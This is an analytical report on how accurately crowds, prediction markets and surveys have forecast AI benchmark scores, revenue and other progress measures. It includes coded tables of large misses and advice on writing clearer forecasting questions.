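Epoch AI divided respondents to the 2025 survey into those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 and those who expected this later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Its average accuracy score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, against +0.059 for the second group. Higher accuracy scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

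Epoch AI points out that people can disagree about the long term without disagreeing about next year's benchmark scores. Someone may expect the scores to rise quickly but doubt that they measure progress towards machines that can do everything. Similarly, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks.

#### One person who knew the answer

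A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament later said they had declined to forecast MMLU because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. GPT-4 later set the record that Hypermind's crowd missed by 14 points. One well-informed person could have improved the forecast more than hundreds of ordinary participants, but people who work with unreleased models must usually keep what they know confidential.

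### Prizes and fees

Better pay might encourage people to research a question properly. Several paid forecasts of AI progress were badly wrong, but the AI forecasting record contains no experiment that paid some forecasters and not others for the same questions.

Steinhardt's 2021 contest offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark, split across four deadlines, with more money for later ones. The first deadline for MATH, where the crowd made its largest error, therefore had less than $1,250 in prizes. Steinhardt also paid the Samotsvety group about $2,500, a high hourly rate, for a separate forecast. He chose the group for its track record and interest in AI, but it also expected far slower progress than occurred, so the small prizes may not fully explain the crowd's error.

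The AI Progress tournament offered $50,000 in prizes, but its scores were still worse than Metaculus' usual level, though its questions may have been harder. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organizers of the 2022 tournament would pay accuracy prizes for the 2024 and 2030 questions only after those dates, so participants had to wait years for some of their rewards. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the tournament also rewarded persuasive arguments, which gave participants a reason to spend effort on something other than accuracy.

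Outside AI, small prizes seem to be enough for decent forecasts. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reviewed 1,141 of Hypermind's play-money markets. Their traders shared €72,000 in prizes over 12 years, or about €63 per market. Halfway through each market's life, Hypermind's average Brier score was 0.119, compared with 0.155 on Polymarket and 0.151 on Kalshi after adjusting for the mix of topics.

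Servan-Schreiber, writing for Hypermind, concludes only that the three are probably in the same range, and even that may overstate Hypermind's accuracy. The report scores each outcome of a market with several possible winners as a separate yes/no question, which makes good scores easier to get. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who knows nothing averages 0.16 by giving each of five candidates 20%, but 0.25 by saying 50% in a two-way market. Only 4% of Hypermind's markets were about science, technology or health, so they provide almost no evidence about AI.

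### Forecasts that go out of date

A crowd forecast can combine opinions from different dates. If many forecasters don't update theirs after important news, the combined forecast will lag behind what any attentive person believes. In the formula, this lag adds to the bias, so adding forecasters won't fix it unless they forecast after the news.

On FrontierMath in the 2025 survey, the median forecast was about 11% before OpenAI announced o3 and 51% afterward. If a quarter of a crowd had given the first figure and the rest the second, the average would be 41%, 10 points below the forecast of those who knew about o3. A median, by contrast, can stay near the old value while most forecasts are old, then jump once most are new.

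The old forecasts happened to help on this question. In general, old forecasts make a crowd more accurate when people overreact to news and less accurate when the news marks a lasting change.

Metaculus gives extra weight to recent forecasts, but this can't help much if few people return to update their forecasts. After Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark in 2022, one reader noticed that Metaculus' expected date for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had barely moved, and wondered whether too few users were forecasting. Another reader asked whether Hypermind's poor forecasts for 2023 still included entries from the previous year that nobody had updated.

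Either suspicion could be right. To test them, an analyst would need to know when each individual forecast was made, then remove the old ones and score the rest. Nobody appears to have done this for AI questions.

### Trading volume and the number of traders

In a prediction market, a well-informed trader can profit by correcting a wrong price, so markets with more money in them should be more accurate. None of the large market studies tests this separately for AI markets.

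Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) reports the most relevant general test of whether trading volume predicts accuracy. Its author, who runs a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, analyzed markets on Polymarket and Kalshi from January 2024 to March 2026. Higher volume was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant relationship.

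The author found only a few dozen AI markets, with $25 million in total volume, mostly about which company would have the best model on a given date. Many run for a week or a month, so they belong to the group of markets in which volume didn't predict accuracy.

In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) used 353 million trades on the same two platforms to test whether prices match how often events happen. More than a month before the outcome, prices on Kalshi were typically too close to 50%, so a price of 70% corresponded to a chance of about 75%. Outside politics, large trades were no better calibrated than small ones, and in Kalshi's political markets they were worse calibrated. The study has no AI category. On Polymarket, technology launches fall under "other", along with celebrity events and jokes.

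#### Why volume is a poor count of people

Trading volume doesn't show how many people took part. A few traders can each bet thousands of dollars, which Asterisk suggests as one reason volume often failed to predict accuracy. Some volume is also fake. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites an estimate that about a quarter of Polymarket's lifetime volume looks like wash trading, in which people in effect trade with themselves to make a market look busy.

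The number of traders may not matter much either, if only a few of them are well informed. The Jerusalem Post reports that Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that roughly 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer.

If 3% of traders are well informed and traders choose markets at random, a market with 16 traders, like Manifold's on the Riemann hypothesis, has a 61% chance of having no well-informed traders, and one with 100 traders has a 5% chance. In practice, these traders don't choose at random and probably prefer markets with a lot of money to win, so small AI markets would be even more likely to have none.

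#### Manifold's AI markets

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* looked at thousands of Manifold markets, including 4,215 about AI. Across all subjects, accuracy improved as trading volume rose from 100 to 10,000 units of play money, with most of the gain in the first 1,000. Above 10,000, accuracy stopped improving or got worse.

It reports only an overall score for the AI markets. Three days after the markets opened, their Brier score was 16.5% better than the score from always forecasting the share of AI markets that resolved "yes". That improvement was close to the middle of the 100 topics it compared.

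Readers then pointed out that the author had selected markets using information from after the forecasts, such as the final number of traders. The author agreed and said the post would come down, so its figures are a rough guide at best. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, which compared the two sites on the same questions, also found no obvious tendency for Manifold markets with more forecasts to do better.

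#### Market rules for small crowds

The trading mechanism can matter most when few people take part. Kalshi uses an order book, in which a trade happens only when a buyer and a seller agree on a price. When few people are trading, someone with good information may find no one to trade with, and the old price stays.

An alternative is the logarithmic market scoring rule, under which a computer program always offers to trade. If traders hold y "yes" contracts and x "no" contracts, the price of "yes" is:

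price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(x/b))

The organizer chooses b, which sets how much it costs to move the price. With b at 100, one person can move the price from 50% to 80% by buying 139 contracts for about 92 units of money. A lower b makes the price cheaper to move, both for informed traders who correct it and for careless traders who distort it.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared the two designs and found that markets with this rule were more accurate than order-book markets, especially on questions with little activity. It also recommends that organizations find their best forecasters and use small crowds of them. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* considers a similar idea for Metaculus, and a commenter there asked how to divide a fixed budget between a few skilled people at $200 an hour and hundreds of low-paid ones. The commenter had never seen good data on this,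 and the AI record contains none.

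## Testing the features together

No single feature reliably separates the large misses from the other forecasts in a table of 30 resolved questions. Distant deadlines, small crowds and clear rules seem to go with more large misses, but each difference disappears if two or three codes change.

The table is a new compilation, and its questions are not a random sample. It includes all ten resolved questions from the 2025 AI Digest survey, the four AI outcomes highlighted from the 2022 tournament and five benchmark questions from Hypermind. The other 11 come from the AI Progress tournament. They cover its types of quantity and its range of deadlines, and include about the same share of large misses as the whole tournament. Because outcomes influenced which questions were chosen, the table's overall rate of large misses is not a reliable estimate of how often crowds make large errors.

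### Coding rules

A large miss is still an outcome in a tail to which the crowd gave less than 10% probability. For the 2022 tournament, the table uses the superforecasters' probabilities and marks the code as doubtful if the domain experts' forecast would change it. The AI Digest survey published no combined distribution, so a numeric question from it counts as a large miss if fewer than 60% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result.

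Only revenue falls below that arbitrary cutoff, and its code is doubtful. Forecasters whose range contained the result normally gave at least a 10% chance to a higher value. Since 57.7% of the ranges contained the result, the average of everyone's forecasts would give a higher value at least a 6% chance, and perhaps more than 10%.

The other codes work as follows:

- Type is "test" for benchmark scores and contests. Other quantities have their own labels.
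- Months ahead runs from the close of forecasting to the date that decided the outcome.
- Starting score is low below 30%, middle from 30% to 60% and high above 60%.
- Criteria are unclear if the test or rules changed, if different organizations measured the start and the result, if the result covered only part of a test or if published results disagree.
- The starting figure shown to forecasters is poor if it was outdated or came from a different kind of test.

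A dash means that the feature doesn't apply or that no figure is available. A question mark means that the code is doubtful.

| Question | Crowd | Type | Months ahead | Starting score | Criteria | Figure shown | Forecasters | Forecast; result | Large miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (language tasks), June 2021 | Metaculus | Test | 4 | High | Clear | – | 71 | 90.4; 90.4 | No |
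| Image-classification index, June 2021 | Metaculus | Test | 4 | – | Unclear | – | 60 | 115.5; 120.9 | Yes? |
| Same index, January 2022 | Metaculus | Test | 10 | – | Unclear | – | 39 | 123.5; 123.7 | No |
| Same index, February 2023 | Metaculus | Test | 22 | – | Unclear? | – | 32 | 130.9; 128.9 | No |
| Computer-vision papers, half-year to June 2021 | Metaculus | Papers | 4 | – | Clear | – | 60 | 8,713; 8,207 | No |
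| Computer-vision papers, two years to February 2023 | Metaculus | Papers | 22 | – | Clear | – | 29 | 44,676; 37,123 | Yes |
| AI safety papers, two years to February 2023 | Metaculus | Papers | 22 | – | Clear | – | 31 | 1,433; 1,211 | No |
| Graphics chips' performance per dollar, January 2022 | Metaculus | Hardware | 10 | – | Clear | – | 45 | 68.8; 23.2 | Yes |
| Total speed of top 500 supercomputers, November 2022 | Metaculus | Hardware | 19 | – | Clear | – | 39 | 5.42; 4.86 | No |
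| IGM share price, June 2021 | Metaculus | Price | 4 | – | Clear | – | 80 | $387; $393 | No |
| IGM share price, February 2023 | Metaculus | Price | 22 | – | Clear | – | 32 | $461; $281 | Yes |
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | Test | 9 | Low | Clear | Good | – | 12.7%; 50.3% | Yes |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | Test | 9 | Middle | Clear | Good | – | 57.1%; 67.5% | Yes |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | Hypermind | Test | 9 | – | Clear | Good | – | 73.0%; 75.3% | No? |
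| Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | Hypermind | Test | 9 | – | Clear | Good | – | 70.4%; 66.6% | No? |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind | Test | 10 | High | Clear | Good | – | 72.5%; 86.4% | Yes |
| MATH, 2024 | Superforecasters | Test | 26 | Middle | Clear | – | – | 9.3% chance; happened | Yes? |
| MMLU, 2024 | Superforecasters | Test | 26 | High | Clear | – | – | 7.2% chance; happened | Yes? |
| QuALITY, 2024 | Superforecasters | Test | 26 | – | Clear | – | – | 20.1% chance; happened | No |
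| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Test | 33 | – | Clear | – | – | 2.3% chance; happened | Yes |
| RE-Bench, 2025 | AI Digest | Test | 12 | – | Unclear | Good | 380 | 1.1; 1.13 | No |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | AI Digest | Test | 12 | High | Clear | Poor | 378 | 88%; 80.9% | No |
| Cybench, 2025 | AI Digest | Test | 12 | Middle | Clear | Poor | 345 | 62%; 82% | No |
| OSWorld, 2025 | AI Digest | Test | 12 | Low | Unclear | Good | 352 | 60%; 72.6% | No |
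| FrontierMath, 2025 | AI Digest | Test | 12 | Low | Unclear | Poor | 353 | 40%; 40.7% | No |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | AI Digest | Revenue | 12 | – | Clear? | Poor | 317 | $16bn; $30.4bn | Yes? |
| Public concern, 2025 | AI Digest | Opinion | 12 | – | Clear | Good | 317 | 2%; 0.6% | No |
| OpenAI raises cybersecurity rating, 2025 | AI Digest | Rating | 12 | – | Clear | Good | – | 60% chance; happened | No |
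| OpenAI raises autonomy rating, 2025 | AI Digest | Rating | 12 | – | Clear | Good | – | 65% chance; happened | No |
| OpenAI raises weapons rating, 2025 | AI Digest | Rating | 12 | – | Unclear | Good | – | 30% chance; happened | No |

The image-classification index is doubtful because its published results disagree. For June 2021, Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) gives a result of 118.29, while Prieto's data give 120.87. For January 2022, Metaculus' 2021 question with the same title gives 121.13, while Prieto's data give 123.71. The gap is 2.58 both times, which suggests the two sources calculated the index differently. A result of 118.29 would fall between the 75th and 96th percentiles of the crowd's forecast, so it might not be a large miss.

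### Counting the large misses

The table contains 11 large misses, four of them doubtful. The last column below treats those four as ordinary errors.

| Feature | Group | All questions | Tests only | All questions, without doubtful misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Tests | 7 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| | Everything else | 4 of 12 | – | 3 of 12 |
| Months ahead | 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
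| | 9 to 12 | 5 of 17 | 3 of 11 | 4 of 17 |
| | 19 or more | 5 of 9 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Starting score | Low | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| | Middle | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| | High | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Criteria | Clear | 10 of 23 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 23 |
| | Unclear | 1 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| Figure shown | Good | 3 of 11 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 11 |
| | Poor | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
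| Forecasters | Under 50 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 7 |
| | 50 to 100 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| | Over 300 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 7 |

The type of quantity made little difference to how often the crowd made large misses, but it again affected their direction. AI did better than the crowd expected on all seven tests with a large miss. Of the other four large misses, three were in the opposite direction and one, on revenue, was in the same direction.

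The apparent link between long horizons and large misses depends largely on which forecasts are used for MATH and MMLU. With the superforecasters' forecasts, large misses occurred on 56% of questions with horizons of at least 19 months, compared with 29% of those with horizons of 9 to 12 months. Using the experts' forecasts instead would remove two misses from the long-horizon group, lowering its rate to 33%.

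The differences by clarity of criteria and by crowd size are just as fragile. Two more misses among the seven unclear questions would close the gap between clear and unclear criteria. With one large miss instead of three, the group with fewer than 50 forecasters would have a lower rate than the larger crowds combined.

Large misses show no pattern by starting score. A low starting score may still go with larger errors in log-odds, because a miss depends on the width of the forecast as well as its center. The table codes the last two features, the starting figure and the number of forecasters, for only 15 and 18 questions respectively.

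The biggest difference is between sources. The AI Digest survey had one large miss in ten questions, and the other sources together had ten in 20. The gap would narrow but remain if the survey's questions on Cybench and public concern also counted as large misses, as they would with a cutoff of 75% instead of 60%. The gap may partly reflect the lenient stand-in rule or the survey respondents' unusually high expectations of AI. The survey also took place after earlier crowds had been badly wrong.

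### The same quantities at different distances

The AI Progress tournament allows a better test of horizon because its three rounds covered many of the same quantities. The round that included Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be* (2020) closed four months before its deadline, and another closed about ten months before. The round that included Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on WikiText-103* (2021) closed 22 months before, though a few of its questions had earlier deadlines.

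Across all 69 resolved questions, the crowd had large misses on 5 of 24 in the four-month round (21%), 9 of 22 in the ten-month round (41%) and 8 of 23 in the 22-month round (35%). Forecasts seem to have done worse beyond four months, but the rounds didn't cover exactly the same quantities, so the next table uses only the 14 that appeared in all three.

| Type of quantity | Number of quantities | Large misses at 4 months | At about 10 months | At about 22 months |
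|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper counts | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Supercomputer speed and software's share of GDP | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 14 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

For these quantities combined, the crowd had as many large misses at four months as at 22. At longer distances, it had fewer large misses on benchmarks but more on paper counts.

The average result on the seven benchmarks was at the 80th percentile of the crowd's forecast in the four-month round, the 67th in the ten-month round and the 50th in the 22-month round. The tournament crowd therefore underestimated results on these benchmarks mainly over short periods. Forecasters tended to assume that the record would stand when only a few months were left, but over longer periods they expected improvement, and on average about the right amount.

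A rule change may explain some of this. Three of the seven benchmark questions in the 22-month round excluded systems trained on extra data, which could have lowered the results.

The six misses on paper counts all come from the slowdown in the big fields, which had little effect on the four-month forecasts.

### Few separate surprises

The paper counts illustrate a wider problem with counting misses, which is that one development can produce several of them. The 11 large misses in the 30-question table fall under about six developments: better language models, a new image-classification record, slower growth in paper counts, a spike in chip prices, a slump in technology shares and a boom in AI companies' revenue. Better language models account for six of the 11.

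Five questions were about MATH or MMLU, and all five forecasts were large misses. The other 13 tests had two large misses, one of them doubtful. A new feature, such as "a test of school or university knowledge", might therefore predict large misses, but it would need testing on other benchmarks. The idea came from looking at these misses, and the five questions repeatedly measure the same two benchmarks as the same kind of system improved.

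A standard formula shows how much such overlap reduces the evidence. If n questions fall into groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, they carry about as much information as this many independent questions:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Thirty questions in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, provide as much information as 10 independent questions. This widens the margin of error on a miss rate of 37% from about 17 percentage points to about 30, even if the sample were random.

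Epoch AI notes that scores on two of the 2025 survey's benchmarks, FrontierMath and OSWorld, are quite correlated with scores on the other three, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability. One announcement can also change the forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 of the survey's scored participants made their predictions before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 did so afterward. Most of the 2025 medians therefore reflect that announcement as well as participants' separate opinions.

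Individual forecasters can have the same problem. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra revisited ten qualitative forecasts she had made in January. She did so because a wave of mathematical results seemed to have overturned her prediction that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The same unexpected results would have affected any crowd forecast about AI and mathematics that was open at the time.

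### Features that occur together

In the AI Progress tournament, rounds with longer horizons drew fewer forecasters per question, with averages of 68 in the four-month round, 39 in the ten-month round and 32 in the 22-month round. Comparing large and small crowds in this tournament therefore mostly means comparing short and long horizons.

In the 30-question table, horizon is also correlated with the source. All ten AI Digest questions had horizons of about a year, and the crowd had a large miss on only one. Without them, the crowd had large misses on 4 of 7 questions at 9 to 12 months and 5 of 9 at longer horizons, so the apparent effect of horizon disappears. Four of the seven questions with unclear criteria also come from the AI Digest survey, which may be why unclear criteria seem to go with fewer large misses.

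A statistical model could separate the effects of these features only if the questions combined them in different ways. The table has no AI Digest question with a four-month deadline and no tournament question with 300 forecasters, so a regression would rely on assumptions about how such questions would have turned out.

Some combinations of features are missing from tables of resolved questions because the questions that had them never got an outcome. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the best result on Penn Treebank, a text-prediction test, by the end of 2024. The question had a horizon of more than three years, only 18 forecasters and unusable criteria, and Metaculus annulled it.

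Late resolutions leave similar gaps. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) had 60 forecasters and closed in June 2025, but it was not resolved when it closed.

### Would a simple rule have done better?

A large miss could mean that the crowd overlooked something or that nobody could reasonably have expected the outcome. Comparing the crowd's forecasts with those from simple rules helps distinguish these cases.

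In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. These results cover questions about climate and weapons as well as AI, and the tournament included many unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, which simple rules predict well.

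The no-change rule does much worse on the AI questions in the table. Ten numeric questions have a known starting value, and the crowd's median was closer to the result than that value was on nine of them. The exception was the question about public concern.

The rule works better on older benchmarks. Seven of the tournament's benchmarks had results for both January 2022 and February 2023, and on five of them the record didn't change. The rule's success therefore depends on which benchmarks people ask about, and they tend to be more interested in new ones with fast-rising scores.

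#### Extending the trend

A trend rule would probably have avoided the large error in Hypermind's forecast for MMLU in June 2023. The record had risen from 44% in August 2021 to 67.5% in June 2022, a gain of 0.97 in log-odds. Repeating that gain gives 85%, close to the actual result of 86.4%, while the crowd forecast 72.5%. If the 44% record was already a year old in August 2021, progress was about half as fast and the rule gives roughly 77%, still closer than the crowd. Forecasters had all the figures they needed, so the error was largely the crowd's fault.

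Always extending the latest jump would have avoided that large error but caused another on MATH that year. The record had risen from 6.9% to 50.3%, and repeating that gain gives 93%. The actual result was 69.6%, which was within the range forecast by Hypermind's crowd.

Extrapolating the trend would have removed about half of the crowd's error on revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $3.6 billion in August 2024 to about $5.5 billion at the end of the year, a pace that multiplies revenue by about 3.6 in 12 months. Applying that pace to the three companies' combined $6.4 billion gives $22.8 billion, compared with the crowd's $16 billion and the actual $30.4 billion. This calculation favors the rule because it uses year-end figures that respondents didn't have.

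The rest of the error seems to come from an unusually good year for AI companies. Even Cotra, who placed third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been "much too bearish about AI revenue" and somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

Forecasters can also be more accurate than an extrapolated trend, as they were on OSWorld, where the crowd had no large miss. Binksmith and colleagues gave respondents a score of 12.24% from April 2024 and a record of 24.5% from the end of that year. Extending that growth in log-odds gives about 54% for the end of 2025, although the two starting scores came from systems that received different information about the screen. The crowd forecast 60%, and the result was 72.6%.

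For the first MATH forecast, in 2021, there was hardly any trend to extend. The no-change rule gives 6.9%, which was correct until the last day. After the result, a reader of *AI forecasting one year in* suggested checking how quickly scores rise on other new benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, where the score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The same gain in log-odds would have taken MATH to about 47%, close to the actual 50.3%. But the reader chose LAMBADA knowing the result, and a forecaster who had chosen a benchmark whose record had not changed would have predicted 7%.

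## How to write better questions about AI progress

Better wording can clarify what forecasters are predicting and keep an incidental detail of the resolution rules from deciding the outcome, but it can't help them foresee a chip shortage or a new training method. Hardly anyone has tested whether better-written questions about AI lead to more accurate forecasts, so most of the advice rests on argument or single cases.

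The table shows how well supported each of nine design choices is. "Evidence" means that an experiment or repeated observations show that the choice matters, though they don't show how much it would reduce errors.

| Design choice | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Several thresholds, or an open numeric range | One case | A FrontierMath market put all scores from 30% to 100% in one option |
| A date question and a fixed-deadline question on the same event | Evidence | Researchers in 2016 gave different forecasts in the two formats |
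| The current score, with its date and recent history | One case | Four poor starting figures in the AI Digest survey went with errors in the same direction |
| The maximum score and the known share of faulty tasks | Argument only | Faulty tasks can lower the highest score a model can reach |
| The evaluator, tools, spending limit and benchmark version | Evidence | The same model scores differently under different settings |
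| A fallback if the benchmark changes, closes or isn't run | Evidence | Several benchmarks have changed or lost their main users |
| A rule for results published on the last day | One case | Google published Minerva's MATH score on the day of the deadline |
| A trend line to compare with the forecast | Evidence | The median forecast in the 2022 tournament didn't clearly beat a trend rule |
| Past jumps on similar benchmarks | One case | LAMBADA had jumped before MATH did, though a reader chose it afterwards |

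### A flawed question

Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes the option "FrontierMath Tier 1-3 >= 80%". The record score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, and traders later put the option at 99%. That price doesn't show whether they expected a score of 81% or 97%.

A single cut-off can also give the worse forecast a better score. Suppose one crowd expected a result of about 45%, another expected about 75%, and the result is 79%. The table shows the probability each crowd gave to a score above each of five thresholds.

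| Threshold | Crowd expecting 45% | Crowd expecting 75% | Result above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 97% | Yes |
| 60% | 15% | 88% | Yes |
| 70% | 6% | 65% | Yes |
| 80% | 3% | 35% | No |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | No |
| Brier score at 80% only | 0.001 | 0.12 | |
| Average Brier score | 0.41 | 0.05 | |

On the 80% threshold alone, the crowd that was 34 points off scores better than the crowd that was 4 points off, but it scores worse on average across all five thresholds.

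Revenue and time horizons have no fixed maximum, unlike benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%. For quantities without a maximum, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend open bounds if there is even a small chance of a value outside the range. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* does this for an index that combines 37 benchmarks. The question has eight ranges, including an open one at each end, and at one point no range had a probability above 29%.

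Adding a date question can show whether a crowd's forecasts are consistent. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours in December 2026 and to reach eight hours in 2030. These medians imply that its doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about three years. Different experts may have set the two medians, but a slowdown that sharp needs an explanation, and neither question alone would have revealed it.

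#### The version and the evaluator

The flawed question doesn't specify a version of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update on June 12, 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five. If every error had made the problem impossible to solve, no model could have scored above 57% on the old version. Many errors were probably less serious, but the choice of version could still have determined how the question resolved.

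The update also shows why a question should give the source and date of any estimate of faulty tasks. Epoch AI had earlier reported errors in about 1 in 20 problems, based on second reviews of a random subsample. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* mentions known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumes 10% to be conservative. Any of these figures would have been far too low in a question written in January 2026.

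The estimate that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified problems were flawed was also too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers later reviewed 138 problems that o3 had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark even if the rest are sound.

Yet the Mythos preview's score of 93.9% shows that models can pass many of the flawed tasks, perhaps partly because they had seen solutions in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Forecasters should therefore treat a maximum score based on flawed tasks as a rough guide.

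Test settings can affect scores even when the benchmark stays the same. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded the software that lets models use tools and retested key models. Epoch AI runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477.

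Naming one evaluator removes most of these differences, and naming the version of its method removes more. The method may also limit how much computing a model can use. For example, Epoch AI allows a model a million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem on FrontierMath. Manifold's market on the capabilities index limits the cost of computing to what a person would earn for doing the same task equally well. That limit is closer to what many people care about, but the judge has to estimate what a person would earn for solving each problem.

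#### The deadline and missing results

A deadline of "by the end of 2026" could refer to when a company releases a model, when someone tests it or when the score appears. Even the time of day can be unclear. The AI Futures Project closed its 2026 survey at the "end of day anywhere on Earth", and readers disagreed about which time zone that meant, with suggestions up to 26 hours apart.

Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* recommends resolving questions with the first update that a named source publishes after a set date. For benchmarks, the organizers could also publish the record one month before and one month after the deadline. The MATH record would have been listed as 6.9% at the end of May 2022 and 50.3% at the end of June, showing readers that the outcome depended on timing.

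Sometimes no result is published. METR warns that it may measure a model long after its release or skip it. Naming a replacement benchmark in the question may not help. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, but later withdrew that endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A named judge can handle cases that nobody foresaw. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell meat grown from cell cultures. Near the end of 2021, the bettors needed a judge because it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". Choosing one in 2016 would have been better, because nobody knew then which ruling would favor whom.

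### The question rewritten

This version uses only figures that were available in January 2026.

A better question might ask for a probability distribution, from 0% to 100%, over the highest FrontierMath score (Tiers 1–3) of any AI model released by December 31, 2026. A linked question would ask for a distribution over the date when Epoch AI first publishes a score of at least 80% under the same rules, including "after 2030". The background would list the scores so far, which are 2% in November 2024, at most 18.7% for OpenAI's o3 (announced in December 2024) and 40.7% at the end of 2025, and say that the last two come from Epoch AI's own tests. It would also say that the highest achievable score may be below 100%, because published figures for the share of faulty problems range from 2% to 10%. Only Epoch AI's own tests on the private problems would count, with one answer per problem and the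 tools and token limit in its published method. The public would have to be able to use the model by 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2026, and Epoch AI would have to publish the score by January 31, 2027. The organizers would also report the record one month before and one month after December 31. If Epoch AI revised the benchmark, scores on the newest version would count if it kept at least 90% of the original problems in original or corrected form; otherwise, only scores on the old version would count. If Epoch AI published no score for any model released after June 30, 2026, the organizers would annul the question and publish the forecasts. A named judge who doesn't forecast on the question would decide any case the rules don't cover and publish the reasons. Before submitting, forecasters would see that the score will be 40.7% with no further progress, 67% if it repeats the gain since o3, and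 89% if it repeats the jump from 2% to 18.7%, with gains measured in log-odds. Anyone whose median is far from 67% would write a sentence explaining why.

The last two figures, 67% and 89%, come from applying earlier gains in log-odds to 40.7%. The rise from 18.7% to 40.7% was a gain of 1.09, and another gain of that size would give 67%. The rise from 2% to 18.7% was a gain of 2.42, which would give 89%.

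The question would have remained usable after the June update. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3, so it keeps more than 90% of the original 300 and its scores would count. Forecasters would still have had to guess how corrections might affect the score, but they would have known that a corrected version could count.

If the Manifold traders were right, the score will be above 80% and the trend line is too low. The figure based on the earlier jump would be closer, though the corrections may also have raised scores. The prompts could therefore make forecasts worse by drawing people towards 67%. Organizers can test this by showing the prompts to a random half of the forecasters.

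### What precise questions cost

A precise question may measure something narrower than what people want to know. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four maintainers of open-source projects would not have accepted many of the AI-written changes they reviewed, even though the changes had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The review covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 tasks. The tasks were small, with official solutions that changed about 17 lines of code on average.

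A forecast of the benchmark score can therefore be accurate and still mislead someone who wants to know how much programming AI can do. Question writers could add a question about what maintainers would accept and have experts judge the result. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" for questions that have no clear source. Using a council brings back some of the uncertainty that precise criteria remove, because forecasters must predict the council's opinion.

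Metaculus recommends replacing a vague question with several precise ones. For example, it splits the question of whether the United States will decline as a world power into questions about the country's economic ranking, the dollar's role as a reserve currency and public debt. This keeps each outcome clear but leaves readers to decide how much each one matters.

Long criteria can deter people from forecasting or lead them to misread the question, as happened with the three-and-a-half-page question on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The rewritten FrontierMath question is many times longer than the original, but a platform could show forecasters the title, recent scores and deadline first and put the other rules in fine print. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* goes further and tells moderators to remove any complication that doesn't make a question more insightful.

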